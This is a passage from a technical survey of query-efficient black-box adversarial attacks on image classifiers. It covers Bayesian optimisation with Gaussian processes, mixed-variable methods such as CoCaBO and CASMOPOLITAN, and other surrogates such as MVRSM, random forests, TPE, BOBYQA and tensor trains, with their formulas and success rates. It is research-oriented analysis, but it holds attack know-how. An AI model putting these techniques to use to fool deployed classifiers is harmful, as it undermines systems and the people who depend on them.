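$$\mu(z) = \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z),$$

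where $\tau^2$ is the variance of any noise in the answers. The prediction is a weighted sum of past losses, in which similar queries generally count for more. The variance shrinks near past queries and doesn't depend on what losses they returned.

For continuous variables, Shukla and colleagues and Suwandi and Yin both use the Matérn-5/2 kernel,

$$k(v, v') = \theta_0^2\left(1 + \sqrt5\, r + \tfrac53 r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt5\, r}, \qquad r^2 = \sum_i \frac{(v_i - v'_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}.$$

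Each $\theta_i$ is a length scale, which is how far variable $i$ must change to make a real difference to the loss. With $\theta_0 = 1$, the kernel is 1 for identical candidates, 0.52 for candidates one length scale apart and 0.14 for candidates two apart. Step 1 usually sets the length scales to the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed losses given those length scales.

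A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best loss so far, counting failures to beat it as zero. Zuo, Dezfouli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimisation for Mixed-Variable Inputs using Value Proposals*, give a closed form, which for a loss to be minimised becomes

$$EI(z) = \big(F_{best} - \mu(z)\big)\,\Phi(\gamma) + s(z)\,\varphi(\gamma), \qquad \gamma = \frac{F_{best} - \mu(z)}{s(z)},$$

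where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve.

Suppose an attacker has made two queries, P with a rescaled loss of −1 and Q with a rescaled loss of +1. They are unrelated (kernel value 0), and there is no noise. (Because of the rescaling, −1 doesn't mean that the attack succeeded.) The attacker compares three candidates:

| Candidate | Kernel value with P | Kernel value with Q | Predicted loss | Uncertainty $s$ | Expected improvement |
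|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost a copy of P | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Somewhat like P | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Unlike both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The near-copy has the lowest predicted loss, but it can hardly be much better than P. The second candidate is chosen because it is promising and uncertain. Another popular rule picks the candidate with the lowest $\mu - 2s$, which puts the second and third candidates almost level, at −2.00 and −1.98. Shukla and colleagues found that all four acquisition functions they tried in their attack worked equally well.

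### Attacks at low resolution

Standard Gaussian processes work poorly with thousands of variables because, after a few hundred queries, nearly every candidate is still far from any data. Shukla and colleagues' Bayes-Attack therefore searches over a perturbation of only 48 to 972 numbers. It enlarges the perturbation to the size of the image by turning each number into a block of equal values (nearest-neighbour upsampling), clips the result to the perturbation limit and adds it to the image.

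The experiments tested untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 images, an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.05 and a budget of 200 queries. The table gives the success rates.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 15.2% | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| Bandits | 56.6% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Parsimonious | 72.3% | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| Bayes-Attack | 74.2% | 81.6% | 63.0% |

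Bayes-Attack beat the best rival by about 11 points on Inception v3 but by less than one on VGG-16. Its successful attacks took 13 to 22 queries on average, compared with 79 to 84 for Parsimonious. With budgets above 1,000 queries, Parsimonious and Bandits both did better than Bayes-Attack.

The median successful attack took six queries on all three classifiers. Since Bayes-Attack begins with five random queries, at least half of its successes came no later than the first query the Gaussian process chose. The low resolution is probably much of the reason. The random queries draw each number from a standard normal distribution, and about 96% of such draws lie outside ±0.05. Clipping turns these into +0.05 or −0.05, so the attack starts with random blocks that are mostly at the extremes. Meunier and colleagues found that such random tiles often fool a classifier at the first attempt. Shukla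 and colleagues didn't compare Bayes-Attack with random search over the same blocks, so their results don't show how much the model added.

A separate test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. Searching at lower resolutions worked better than searching over all 784 values, but nine values were too few.

### Resolution as a discrete choice

Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, found that the best resolution varied from image to image, so their attack selects it automatically. Every 40 queries, the program converts all past perturbations to each candidate resolution, fits a separate Gaussian process to each version, and keeps the resolution with the highest marginal likelihood. Every version uses the same losses, so the program makes no extra queries to compare resolutions. Unlike the choice of a patch's position or a photo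 filter in a mixed attack, this discrete choice doesn't involve the acquisition function.

They also tried an additive Gaussian process, which assumes that the loss is a sum of functions of separate groups of variables. On CIFAR-10 they divided 588 variables (14 × 14 × 3) into 12 groups of 49, so the program could search each group separately. The program drew 20 random groupings and kept the one with the highest marginal likelihood.

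All the attacks in the table were targeted, with a limit of 0.05. The median query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | Median queries | ImageNet: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 72% | 141 | 16% | 1,113 |
| With automatic resolution | 87% | 159 | 32% | 922 |
| Additive Gaussian process | 87% | 154 | 60% | 1,247 |
| GenAttack (evolutionary) | 68% | 246 | 12% | 1,354 |
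| AutoZOOM (estimated gradients) | 38% | 102 | 2% | 1,451 |

The CIFAR-10 results come from 450 attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries, and the ImageNet results from only 50 attacks with a budget of 2,000. The plain Gaussian process therefore beat GenAttack on ImageNet by only two attacks, while the additive version's lead of 24 is much more convincing. AutoZOOM's low success rates are partly due to a mismatch in norms, because it is designed to keep the L2 size small but its examples counted as successes only if they met an L-infinity limit. On MNIST, where most methods succeeded over 90% of the time, AutoZOOM had the highest rate, 99%, but its median was 229 queries, compared with 75 for the Gaussian process with automatic resolution.

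Choosing the resolution automatically may help partly because it avoids poor resolutions. In a smaller test on 27 CIFAR-10 images, attacks using the plain Gaussian process succeeded 52% of the time with an 8 × 8 grid, 81% with 14 × 14 and 83% with 16 × 16.

### Continuous attacks in 2026

GRAPE, which Suwandi and Yin published in August 2026, searches at full resolution, with one variable for each pixel position (784 on MNIST and 1,024 on CIFAR-10). A Gaussian process fitted to losses also predicts the slope of the loss in any direction, with an uncertainty. GRAPE uses five queries to reduce the uncertainty about the slope at the current point, then takes up to 30 steps downhill and queries the classifier after each one.

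An earlier method, MPD, steps in the direction that is most likely to lower the loss. Suwandi and Yin's objection is that a nearly certain decrease can also be tiny. For a direction whose slope has predicted mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, they instead maximise the expected decrease, given that the loss does decrease:

$$s\left[\frac{\varphi(m/s)}{\Phi(-m/s)} - \frac{m}{s}\right].$$

Slopes of −2 ± 1 and −0.2 ± 0.1 each have a 97.7% chance of being downhill, but the formula gives 2.05 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

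The next table shows the average number of queries per attack, counting a failed attack as the full budget of 2,000 on MNIST or 4,000 on CIFAR-10. TuRBO confines its search to a few trust regions, and NeST-BO estimates both the slope and the curvature of the loss.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| TuRBO | 1,143 | 1,239 |
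| MPD | 827 | 1,338 |
| NeST-BO | 719 | 1,123 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

(The random-search result on MNIST has a reported standard deviation of 498, which is impossible for an average of 1,971 if no attack can count for more than 2,000.)

GRAPE has a large lead over MPD, but its step size may explain part of it. Suwandi and Yin set GRAPE's steps to 10% of the diameter of the search space and MPD's to 1%. On MNIST, a step spread evenly over all pixels changes each one by 0.06 with GRAPE and by 0.006 with MPD. Moving in a straight line from no change to the limit of 0.3 therefore takes 5 steps with GRAPE and 50 with MPD. When they replaced GRAPE's slope-measuring queries with random ones, it still needed only 371 queries on MNIST. They credit its rule for choosing directions, but the comparison with MPD doesn't separate the effect of that rule from the effect of the longer steps.

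These results also don't show how GRAPE compares with other attacks from outside Bayesian optimisation, since random search was the only one tested. The limits were also generous, and the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.2 is four times the one Ru, Cobb and colleagues used.

### CoCaBO: bandits for the categories

GRAPE needs gradients, and a choice between photo filters has none. Suwandi and Yin tested it on a discrete problem, choosing among 5,014 prompts for a language model, but each prompt had a position in a continuous space, so GRAPE could round every step to the nearest prompt. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation also has trouble with categories that lack such positions, because the Matérn kernel needs a distance between candidates and step 2 of the loop usually follows the gradient of the acquisition function.

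*Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs* (Ru, Alvi and colleagues, 2019) presents CoCaBO, an algorithm that chooses categorical and continuous values by different methods. Each categorical variable has its own bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards and gradually favours those that have given high rewards. In each round, the bandits choose all the categories, then CoCaBO holds these fixed and maximises the acquisition function over the continuous variables. After the query, every bandit receives the same reward, which depends on the result. The bandits use EXP3, which allows for rewards that change over time. This matters because a category tends to look better later in the search, when the continuous values have improved.

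A single Gaussian process still covers all the data. Its categorical kernel $k_h$ is proportional to the share of categorical variables on which two candidates agree. Ru, Alvi and colleagues combine it with a continuous kernel $k_v$:

$$k(z, z') = \lambda\, k_h k_v + (1 - \lambda)(k_h + k_v).$$

The sum alone describes a loss of the form $a(h) + b(v)$, which can't represent the earlier example where each patch position had its own best brightness. The product can represent such interactions, but it is zero whenever two candidates share no category. This happens often early in a search, and evaluating one candidate would then give the model no information about the other. The mixture avoids both problems. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5, or fitting it to the data, gave the best results.

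CoCaBO outperformed the other methods on almost all the test problems, which included tuning machine-learning programs and designing small neural networks. In a separate test, its Gaussian process predicted better than one with one-hot encoding on five of six functions. None of these problems had more than five categorical variables.

The guarantee for the bandits gets weaker as the number of variables and options grows. It limits their regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best single option. For $c$ categorical variables with $N$ options each, the regret after $T$ queries is at most

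$$2.63\, c\, \sqrt{T N \ln N}.$$

The attack in *Think Global and Act Local* has 42 variables with 14 options each, one variable with three options, and a budget of 250 queries. For one of the 14-option variables, the regret bound is about 253. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over 250 queries cannot exceed 250, and the bound provides no useful guarantee.

CoCaBO uses one bandit per variable, so 14 queries are enough to try every value of every variable. *Think Global and Act Local* therefore overstates the problem when it objects that a bandit must try every option at least once while the number of combinations grows exponentially. A more serious problem is that all the bandits share one reward. If one bad choice among 43 ruins a query, all 43 bandits record a poor result, including the 42 that made good choices. With so many variables changing at once, it may take far more than 250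 queries to identify which choices helped.

The bandits also choose categories without using the Gaussian process, even when it already predicts which ones will do well. Zuo and colleagues removed the bandits. For every combination of categories, their method finds the continuous values with the highest expected improvement, then queries the best candidate overall. The Gaussian process now guides the choice of both categories and continuous values, but each query requires one search per combination. Three variables with three options each need only 27 searches, whereas the attack with 43 categorical variables would need about $4 \times 10^{48}$.

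### CASMOPOLITAN: one model for everything

CASMOPOLITAN, the algorithm in *Think Global and Act Local*, also chooses categories and continuous values with one Gaussian process, but it searches only part of the space before each query. Its categorical kernel is

$$k_h(h, h') = \exp\left(\frac{\ell_1\delta_1 + \ell_2\delta_2 + \cdots + \ell_{d_h}\delta_{d_h}}{d_h}\right),$$

where $d_h$ is the number of categorical variables, $\delta_i = \delta(h_i, h'_i)$ is 1 if the two candidates agree on variable $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\ell_i$ is a weight that the program fits to the data.

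Suppose there are three categorical variables, each with a weight of 1: the shape of a patch, its position and the filter inside it. The kernel is $e \approx 2.72$ when two choices agree on all three variables, $\exp(2/3) \approx 1.95$ when they agree on two, $\exp(1/3) \approx 1.40$ when they agree on one, and 1 when they agree on none. Divided by the value for identical choices, these become 1, 0.72, 0.51 and 0.37. CoCaBO's kernel would give 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

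The weights let some variables matter more than others. If position has a weight of 3, two attacks that share only their position get $\exp(1) \approx 2.72$, while two that share shape and filter but not position still get 1.95. (The paper calls the weights length scales, but they work the other way round, since a larger weight makes a variable more important.)

CASMOPOLITAN puts this kernel into CoCaBO's mixture of sum and product, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a Matérn-5/2 kernel for the continuous variables. The product is more robust here than in CoCaBO because the categorical kernel never falls below 1 when the weights are positive. Even if two attacks share no category, the model can use one to predict the other if their continuous values are close.

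Two candidates with Hamming distance $H$ differ on $H$ variables and agree on the other $d_h - H$, so with equal weights the categorical kernel is a constant times $\exp(-\ell H / d_h)$. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) identifies this as the common squared-exponential kernel with $\sqrt{H}$ in place of ordinary distance, and proves that the same substitution works for any continuous kernel that depends only on distance.

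Counting agreements ignores any order among the options. If a patch can go in 14 columns, column 11 counts as equally different from column 12 and column 1. For ordered variables, *Think Global and Act Local* suggests replacing $\delta$ with $1 - d/d_{\max}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two values and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance. Columns 11 and 12 then score 0.92, and columns 11 and 1 score 0.23. On a small test problem with two ordered variables of 51 values each, this version found the optimum in all 20 trials and was faster than the unordered version.

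### Trust regions, local search and restarts

CASMOPOLITAN looks for its next query only near the best attack so far, within two trust regions. The continuous region is a box around the best continuous values. The categorical region contains every combination that differs from the best one, $h^*$, in at most $L$ variables:

$$\left\{h : \sum_{i=1}^{d_h} \big(1 - \delta(h_i, h^*_i)\big) \le L\right\}.$$

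The formula printed in *Think Global and Act Local* has $\delta$ where this one has $1 - \delta$, so it counts agreements instead of differences. With three variables and $L = 1$, it would exclude the best combination itself. This must be a misprint, because both the paper's text and the summary of the algorithm in *MOCA-HESP* (2025) describe the region in terms of differences.

For 42 variables with 14 options each, the region limits the search to 547 of the more than $10^{48}$ possible combinations when $L = 1$, and to about 146,000 when $L = 2$. By default, both regions grow by half after two improvements in a row and shrink by a third after 40 failures in a row.

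Within the regions, the program changes one randomly chosen category, keeps the change if the acquisition function (expected improvement by default) rises, and then takes one gradient step on the continuous values. It repeats both moves up to 100 times, runs the whole search three times and queries the best candidate it found. CoCaBO, by contrast, chooses the categories once and does not revise them to suit the continuous values.

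This alternation runs on the surrogate model, so it uses no queries. It can still get stuck, because the program evaluates a new category with continuous values tuned for the old one and rejects the change if the acquisition function falls. The same thing happened to the attacker in the earlier example, who tuned the brightness for position A and then found that every other position looked worse.

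When either region reaches its minimum size, CASMOPOLITAN restarts elsewhere. It fits a second Gaussian process only to the best points from earlier runs, and uses this model to pick a new centre with a good predicted value or high uncertainty. On a 20-variable test function, this restart method did slightly better than restarting at random (p = 0.048 over ten trials) and took 1.9% longer.

Short attacks may end before a restart. In a test problem with 50 categorical variables, the categorical region started with $L = 40$. Shrinking it by a third each time and rounding down gives 26, 17, 11, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Each of these eight reductions takes 40 failures, so a restart needs at least 320 queries. The continuous region takes even longer to reach its minimum. With settings like these, none of the 250-query attacks in the paper could have restarted.

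The experiments outside image attacks suggest that both the kernel and the trust regions help. On problems with two or three categorical variables, CoCaBO did well and TuRBO with one-hot encoding did poorly. With 50 binary variables and three continuous ones, TuRBO outperformed CoCaBO, so limiting the search area mattered more there than treating categories properly. CASMOPOLITAN, which does both, performed best overall. Adding its parts one at a time showed that the kernel helped on most problems and that the trust regions helped most on the two largest, which had 80 and 200 variables.

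*Bounce* (2023) notes that mixed methods handle large numbers of variables less well than continuous methods do. Its method starts with a low-dimensional version of the problem and adds dimensions as the search proceeds.

### What the convergence theorems assume

*Think Global and Act Local* proves one result about a single run between restarts and another about many restarts. The first is that a run either stops at a local optimum, where no nearby candidate is better, or converges to the global optimum, the best possible attack. This result assumes that the loss is bounded and that the Gaussian process is accurate, with negligible uncertainty, once the trust regions are small. According to the paper, the second assumption holds only as the amount of data within the regions grows without limit.

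The proof for mixed problems also has a gap. A run that never stops must keep finding improvements, and a bounded sequence of improving values converges, but the proof doesn't show that the limit is the global optimum.

The second result is that the average gap between the global optimum and the optima found in successive runs shrinks towards zero as the number of restarts grows. It needs the assumptions above and also requires that some function passes through all the local optima of the loss, shares its global optimum and fits the second Gaussian process. This extra assumption is weaker than the usual one that the whole loss fits the model. However, the guarantee is stated in terms of restarts, each of which may take hundreds of queries.

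For a purely categorical problem, the bound on the average gap after $I$ restarts has the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_1\, \beta_I\, \gamma_I}{I}},$$

where $C_1$ is a constant, $\beta_I$ grows slowly and $\gamma_I$ is the maximum information gain, the most that $I$ observations could reveal about the function. The paper shows that $\gamma_I$ is at most of the order of $\tilde N \log I$, where $\tilde N = n_1 n_2 \cdots n_{d_h}$ is the number of combinations of categories.

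The bound grows exponentially because the kernel allows each combination to have a value that the others don't fully determine, so there may be $\tilde N$ separate values to learn. Ten binary variables have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have about a million. For mixed problems, the bound contains $\tilde N$ multiplied by a term for the continuous variables.

In the categorical case, the bound becomes small only when the number of restarts is well above $\tilde N$. By then an attacker could have queried every combination, so the theorem doesn't show that CASMOPOLITAN beats exhaustive search. It also doesn't show that the algorithm is slow, since an upper bound can be far above what happens in practice. An attacker needs only a negative loss, which is easier to find than what the theorems require, but the theorems don't bound the number of queries this takes.

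## Which surrogate models other than Gaussian processes have been used?

*Think Global and Act Local* notes that the time needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of queries. The models below avoid most of that growth, handle categorical variables without a kernel, or both. Most of them give a cruder estimate of uncertainty than a Gaussian process does, or none.

### MVRSM: a model with kinks at whole numbers

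Bliek, Guijt and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Mixed-Variable Optimisation Using a Surrogate Model that Satisfies Integer Constraints*, present MVRSM, an algorithm for problems with integer and continuous variables. Its surrogate model is a weighted sum of $D$ rectified linear units:

$$g(h, v) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} c_k \max\left(0,\; w_k^\top h + u_k^\top v + b_k\right).$$

Each unit is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so it has a kink at the boundary. The program fixes every $w_k$, $u_k$ and $b_k$ before the search starts and learns only the weights $c_k$.

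Suppose an attacker can put a patch in column 0, 1, 2 or 3 and nothing else varies. MVRSM uses units such as $\max(0, h)$ and $\max(0, h-1)$, whose kinks all lie at whole numbers. After a few queries the model might be

$$g(h) = 0.6 - 0.5\max(0, h) + 0.7\max(0, h-1),$$

which gives 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the four columns. The model is a straight line between columns, so it can't dip there, and its lowest point is exactly at column 1. A parabola through the first three values would have its lowest point at 1.21, and the attacker would have to round.

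If the patch also has a brightness $v$, some units must depend on both variables, or the model can't represent their interaction. On a chart with the column $h$ on the horizontal axis and $v$ on the vertical one, the units in $h$ alone have kinks along vertical lines at whole numbers, and the mixed units have kinks along slanted lines. A strict local minimum needs kinks in two directions, so it must lie where two lines cross. Two slanted lines with different slopes could cross at a fractional value such as $h = 1.4$. MVRSM gives all the slanted lines the same slope, so they never cross each other, and every crossing lies on a vertical line, where $h$ is a whole number.

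The general proof works the same way. With $n$ integer and $m$ continuous variables, a strict local minimum needs $n + m$ independent kinks. The mixed units take their directions from only $m$ random vectors, so they supply at most $m$ of these kinks. At least $n$ must therefore come from integer units, which have kinks where $h_i$ or the difference $h_i - h_{i-1}$ is a whole number. Together, these conditions force every $h_i$ to be whole.

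The proof doesn't cover minima at the limits of the continuous variables. For example, $g(h,v) = -0.5\max(0,h) + \max(0, h+v-1.5)$, with $v$ between 0 and 1, has its minimum at $h = 1.5$, $v = 0$, where the line $h+v=1.5$ meets the edge of the permitted range. Image attacks could easily run into this because successful perturbations are often at the limit, and the attacker would then have to round the discrete variables after all.

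### Updating the weights and exploring

After each query, MVRSM corrects the weights by recursive least squares. Let $\phi$ hold the values of the $D$ units at the new query and $y$ the observed loss. In its standard form, the update is

$$\kappa = \frac{P\phi}{1 + \phi^\top P\phi}, \qquad c \leftarrow c + \kappa\,(y - \phi^\top c), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \kappa\,\phi^\top P.$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the $D \times D$ matrix $P$ controls how much that error changes each weight. Suppose there is a single unit, with $\phi = 2$, $c = 0.5$ and $P = 1$. The model predicts 1, but the value computed from the classifier's output is 2. Then $\kappa = 0.4$, so the weight rises to 0.9 and the prediction to 1.8. $P$ falls to 0.2, so the next error will change the weight less.

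The program can now discard the query, because $c$ and $P$ hold everything it needs. Each update takes on the order of $D^2$ operations, regardless of how many queries came before. To find the next candidate, the program runs 20 steps of L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, on the model. This search doesn't slow down either, because the number of units stays fixed.

MVRSM does not estimate uncertainty, so it explores by randomly changing each candidate before querying it. In an earlier version of the same paper, Bliek, Guijt and colleagues (2020) give each integer variable a $1/d$ chance of changing, usually by one step, where $d$ is the total number of variables. They add normally distributed noise to each continuous variable, with a standard deviation of 10% of its range divided by $\sqrt{d}$. In an attack with 43 categorical and 42 continuous variables, like the one in *Think Global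 and Act Local*, the random changes would leave every category as it was in about 60% of queries. The noise on each continuous variable would have a standard deviation of about 1% of its range.

The computation per query is constant but not necessarily small. MVRSM creates roughly four units for every option of every integer variable, and a matching number for the continuous ones. That attack needs more than 4,000 units, so $P$ has over 16 million entries. Updating $P$ once takes about as much arithmetic as inverting the 250 × 250 kernel matrix of a Gaussian process, although the Gaussian process repeats the inversion many times while fitting its kernel. MVRSM's speed advantage therefore grows mainly in attacks longer than 250 queries. The model also still depends heavily on its starting weights, which are 1 for integer units and 0 for mixed ones, because 250 losses can't determine 4,000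 weights.

MVRSM also has to number the categories. It can still fit a separate value to each option, because its surrogate can have a kink at every whole number. But L-BFGS moves through the options in order, so it can settle at filter 2 and never reach a better filter 9. The units that model differences between integer variables link each one only to the one before it in the list, so the order of the variables matters too.

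### How MVRSM did on its own benchmarks

MVRSM clearly outperformed random search, SMAC and HyperOpt (which uses tree-structured Parzen estimators) on three synthetic functions, the largest with 119 integer and 119 continuous variables. CoCaBO and ordinary Bayesian optimisation became too slow to run on the largest function. Neither version of the MVRSM paper included an image attack among its benchmarks, but *Think Global and Act Local* later tested MVRSM on one.

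The results were closer on the two practical problems, which were tuning a machine-learning program with 135 settings and designing a gas filter with 49 categorical and five continuous variables. MVRSM beat random search on both but didn't differ significantly from the other surrogate methods, with only seven runs each. An ordinary Gaussian process with rounding did best on two smaller synthetic problems, with 10 and 16 variables.

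A later comparison suggests that MVRSM owes much of its success to its random changes. Bliek, Guijt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking surrogate-based optimisation algorithms on expensive black-box functions*, used a version of the gas-filter problem with only the 49 categorical variables. They tested how well each model predicted the values of the 1,000 best designs found by any algorithm. MVRSM's model had fitted its own training data almost perfectly, but its average error on these designs was 11.58, compared with 0.84 for a Gaussian process. Yet MVRSM's designs were not significantly worse than those from the Gaussian process. IDONE, an older algorithm that uses the same model on this problem but explores less, failed to beat random search.

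### SMAC: a forest of decision trees

SMAC, a program for tuning other programs, uses a random forest as its surrogate model. Each tree groups past queries by a series of tests, such as "is the brightness below 0.65?" or "is the patch at place C?", and predicts a new query's loss as the average loss of the past queries in the same group. The forest's prediction is the average over its trees. Testing for a category requires no distance or order between categories, so the trees can use categorical variables directly.

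The random forest's uncertainty estimate comes from disagreement among its trees. The trees differ because each is fitted to a random resample of the data and each split considers only a random subset of the variables. *Think Global and Act Local* argues that the estimate is less accurate because it depends on this randomness in how the trees are built, and that random forests overfit easily.

Recall the attacker who can put a grey patch at A, B or C, where only C with a brightness between about 0.54 and 0.66 succeeds. Suppose four queries have given these losses:

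| Place | Brightness | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.43 |

One tree splits only on brightness, at 0.65, and predicts a loss of 0.04 for every darker patch. Another also splits on place and predicts 0.03 for darker patches at C. For a patch at C with brightness 0.6, the two predictions are close, so the forest predicts about 0.035 with low estimated uncertainty. But the true loss is −0.02, so the attack would succeed.

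Since each prediction is an average of observed losses, it can't fall below the lowest loss so far. A forest therefore never predicts a successful attack until one has happened. Before then, a candidate can look like a possible success only if the trees disagree about it. Trees also predict poorly for options with no data. None of the four queries used place B, yet every tree still assigns B to some group and returns that group's average.

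This weakness may matter less in practice than it seems. In the 2023 benchmark, Bliek and colleagues trained several models on data from random search and tested them on the best designs. A random forest had a lower error than a Gaussian process on the gas filter (0.97 against 1.30) and on a problem with ten continuous variables (0.76 against 1.15). SMAC adds exploration by alternating between points chosen using the model and random points. By default it also often repeats earlier queries, a feature that Bliek and colleagues turned off. Repetition helps when outputs are noisy but wastes queries on a classifier that always returns the same output for the same image.

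### TPE: comparing good queries with bad ones

A tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), the model in HyperOpt, doesn't predict the loss of a candidate. It divides past queries into a small group with the lowest losses and a larger group with the rest, then estimates how common each value of each variable is in both groups. Writing $p_{good}$ and $p_{bad}$ for the two estimated densities, it draws candidates from the good density and queries the one with the highest ratio

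$$\frac{p_{good}(h, v)}{p_{bad}(h, v)}.$$

For a continuous variable, the program builds each density from small bell curves centred on past values. For a categorical variable, it counts how often each option occurs and adds a little to every count so that no option has zero probability. Exploration comes from the width of the bell curves, the added counts and the random draws. The program does not estimate uncertainty separately.

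Suppose that after 20 queries in the grey-patch example, the good group has three patches at C and two at A, and the bad group has three at C, five at A and seven at B. Ignoring the added counts, C makes up 60% of the good group and 20% of the bad one, a ratio of 3. The ratio is 1.2 for A and 0 for B, so TPE will mostly try C.

TPE scores each variable separately, so it can miss interactions between them. Suppose the three good patches at C have a brightness near 0.5, the two at A have a brightness near 0.2, and the bad ones are spread evenly. The estimator then favours 0.5 over 0.2 everywhere, even at A, where 0.2 gives a lower loss (0.05 rather than 0.14). Bliek and colleagues describe this failure to model complex interactions as TPE's main disadvantage, but note that TPE is fast and has worked with more than 200 variables.

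SMAC and TPE can handle conditional variables, which exist only when another variable has a certain value. Attacks have many of these, such as the intensity of a filter that the attacker may not use. MVRSM keeps such variables in its model even when they have no effect. In the 2023 benchmark, SMAC and HyperOpt significantly outperformed every other method on the only problem with conditional variables, the tuning problem with 135 settings.

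*Think Global and Act Local* lists SMAC and TPE among the baselines for its mixed problems, which include an image attack. Its discussion of the attack does not report separate results for either method.

### BOBYQA: a local polynomial for a few pixels at a time

Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, use a surrogate model for continuous variables only. BOBYQA, a general-purpose optimiser from 2009, fits a polynomial around the best point so far:

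$$m(x + p) = a + c^\top p + \tfrac12\, p^\top M p.$$

BOBYQA fits a quadratic polynomial that exactly matches the observed loss at a set of past queries. It then minimises the quadratic within a trust region, queries the classifier at the resulting point and refits. A quadratic in $n$ variables has $1 + n + n(n+1)/2$ coefficients, about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image. BOBYQA can work with far fewer queries by choosing, among all the quadratics that match the data, the one whose matrix $M$ of second-order coefficients changes least from the previous step.

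Ughi and colleagues reduce the problem further by changing only 50 values at a time. They start with the values that have the highest local contrast, which worked better than choosing at random. On ImageNet they begin with a 4 × 4 grid of blocks in three colour channels, or 48 variables, and move to finer grids later. A fixed rule determines where to change the image, so the surrogate model is used only to set the size of each change.

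Despite its name, the attack used a linear model in the experiments. For 50 variables, a linear model needs 51 queries and a quadratic model with a diagonal $M$ needs 101, and the quadratic model did not reduce the loss any further per round in the tests. Fitting a linear model to 51 points is close to measuring the slope along each variable in turn. After those 51 queries, the program makes only about five more before it moves to another 50 values. At 56 queries a round, a budget of 3,000 runs out after the attack has tried about 2,700 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

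A linear model always has a minimum at a corner of the permitted range, and the search usually reached a corner within five steps. The method was built for continuous variables, but it ended up setting each variable to plus or minus the limit, much as the Parsimonious attack does.

All the comparisons used targeted attacks. The model-free attacks (GenAttack, Parsimonious and Square Attack) needed fewer queries when the perturbation limits were generous, but the BOBYQA-based attack did better as the limits shrank. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.02 and 3,000 queries, its success rate was 1.15 times that of Square Attack on an undefended network and 1.59 times on one defended by distillation. These comparisons used 900 attacks per limit on each network, so they are fairly reliable.

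There is less evidence for the claim that defences affect the BOBYQA-based attack least. With a limit of 0.01 and 15,000 queries, a defence lowered its success rate by 5.1 percentage points and Parsimonious's by 7.8. If these figures come from the ImageNet tests, the difference is about three attacks, because the tests at this limit used only 149 attacks on the undefended network and 116 on the defended one. Ughi and colleagues recommend Parsimonious for large images when the limit is generous, Square Attack for small images, and their own method for the harder cases.

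### Tensor trains: learning where to sample

An attacker can also discretise every variable and learn which combinations are worth sampling. *Tensor Train Decomposition for Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes such an attack, which uses the optimiser from *PROTES* (Batsheva, Chertkov and colleagues, 2023). The attack changes up to 5,000 pixels, with three options for each, which gives 3⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

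PROTES keeps a probability for every combination in compressed form. Each option of each variable has a small matrix, and the probability of a combination is proportional to the product of the matrices for its options:

$$P[n_1, n_2, \ldots, n_d] \propto G_1[n_1]\, G_2[n_2] \cdots G_d[n_d].$$

A tensor train stores a matrix for each option of each variable and predicts the objective by multiplying the matrices for the chosen options. The first matrix has a single row and the last has a single column, so the product is a number. The other matrices are $R \times R$, where $R$ is called the rank. With $d$ variables of $N$ options each, the model stores fewer than $dNR^2$ numbers. For 5,000 pixels with three options each and rank 5, that is fewer than 375,000.

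The rank determines which interactions the distribution can represent. Suppose a patch works at A only if it is dark and at C only if it is bright. With rank 1, each option has a single number, so the distribution treats position and brightness as independent. If A and C are equally likely, and dark and bright are too, each combination gets a quarter of the samples, and half the samples fail. With rank 2, A can be the row $(1, 0)$ and C the row $(0, 1)$, with dark as the column $(1, 0)^\top$ and bright as the column $(0, 1)^\top$. The product is then 1 for dark at A and bright at C, and 0 for the two combinations that fail.

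The search starts from a random tensor train and repeats four steps:

1. Sample $K$ combinations from the current distribution.
2. Query the classifier with each one.
3. Keep the $k$ combinations with the lowest losses.
4. Take several gradient steps that raise the sum of $\log P$ over those $k$ combinations.

PROTES uses the gradient of $P$, which the attacker can calculate while treating the classifier as a black box. The update uses the losses only to select the best combinations. PROTES therefore never predicts the loss of a new candidate, so it isn't a surrogate model in the sense used so far. Its computing time per query stays constant as the number of queries grows.

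PROTES can also build some constraints into the starting distribution by giving forbidden combinations zero probability. A limit on the number of changed pixels would suit this approach because the matrices can keep a running count along the chain, although a higher limit needs a higher rank.

Batsheva and colleagues tested the method on 20 general optimisation problems, none of them an image attack, and got the best result on 19 with the same settings throughout. *Higher-Order vs. Quadratic Binary Optimization* (2026) applies the method to problems with binary variables.

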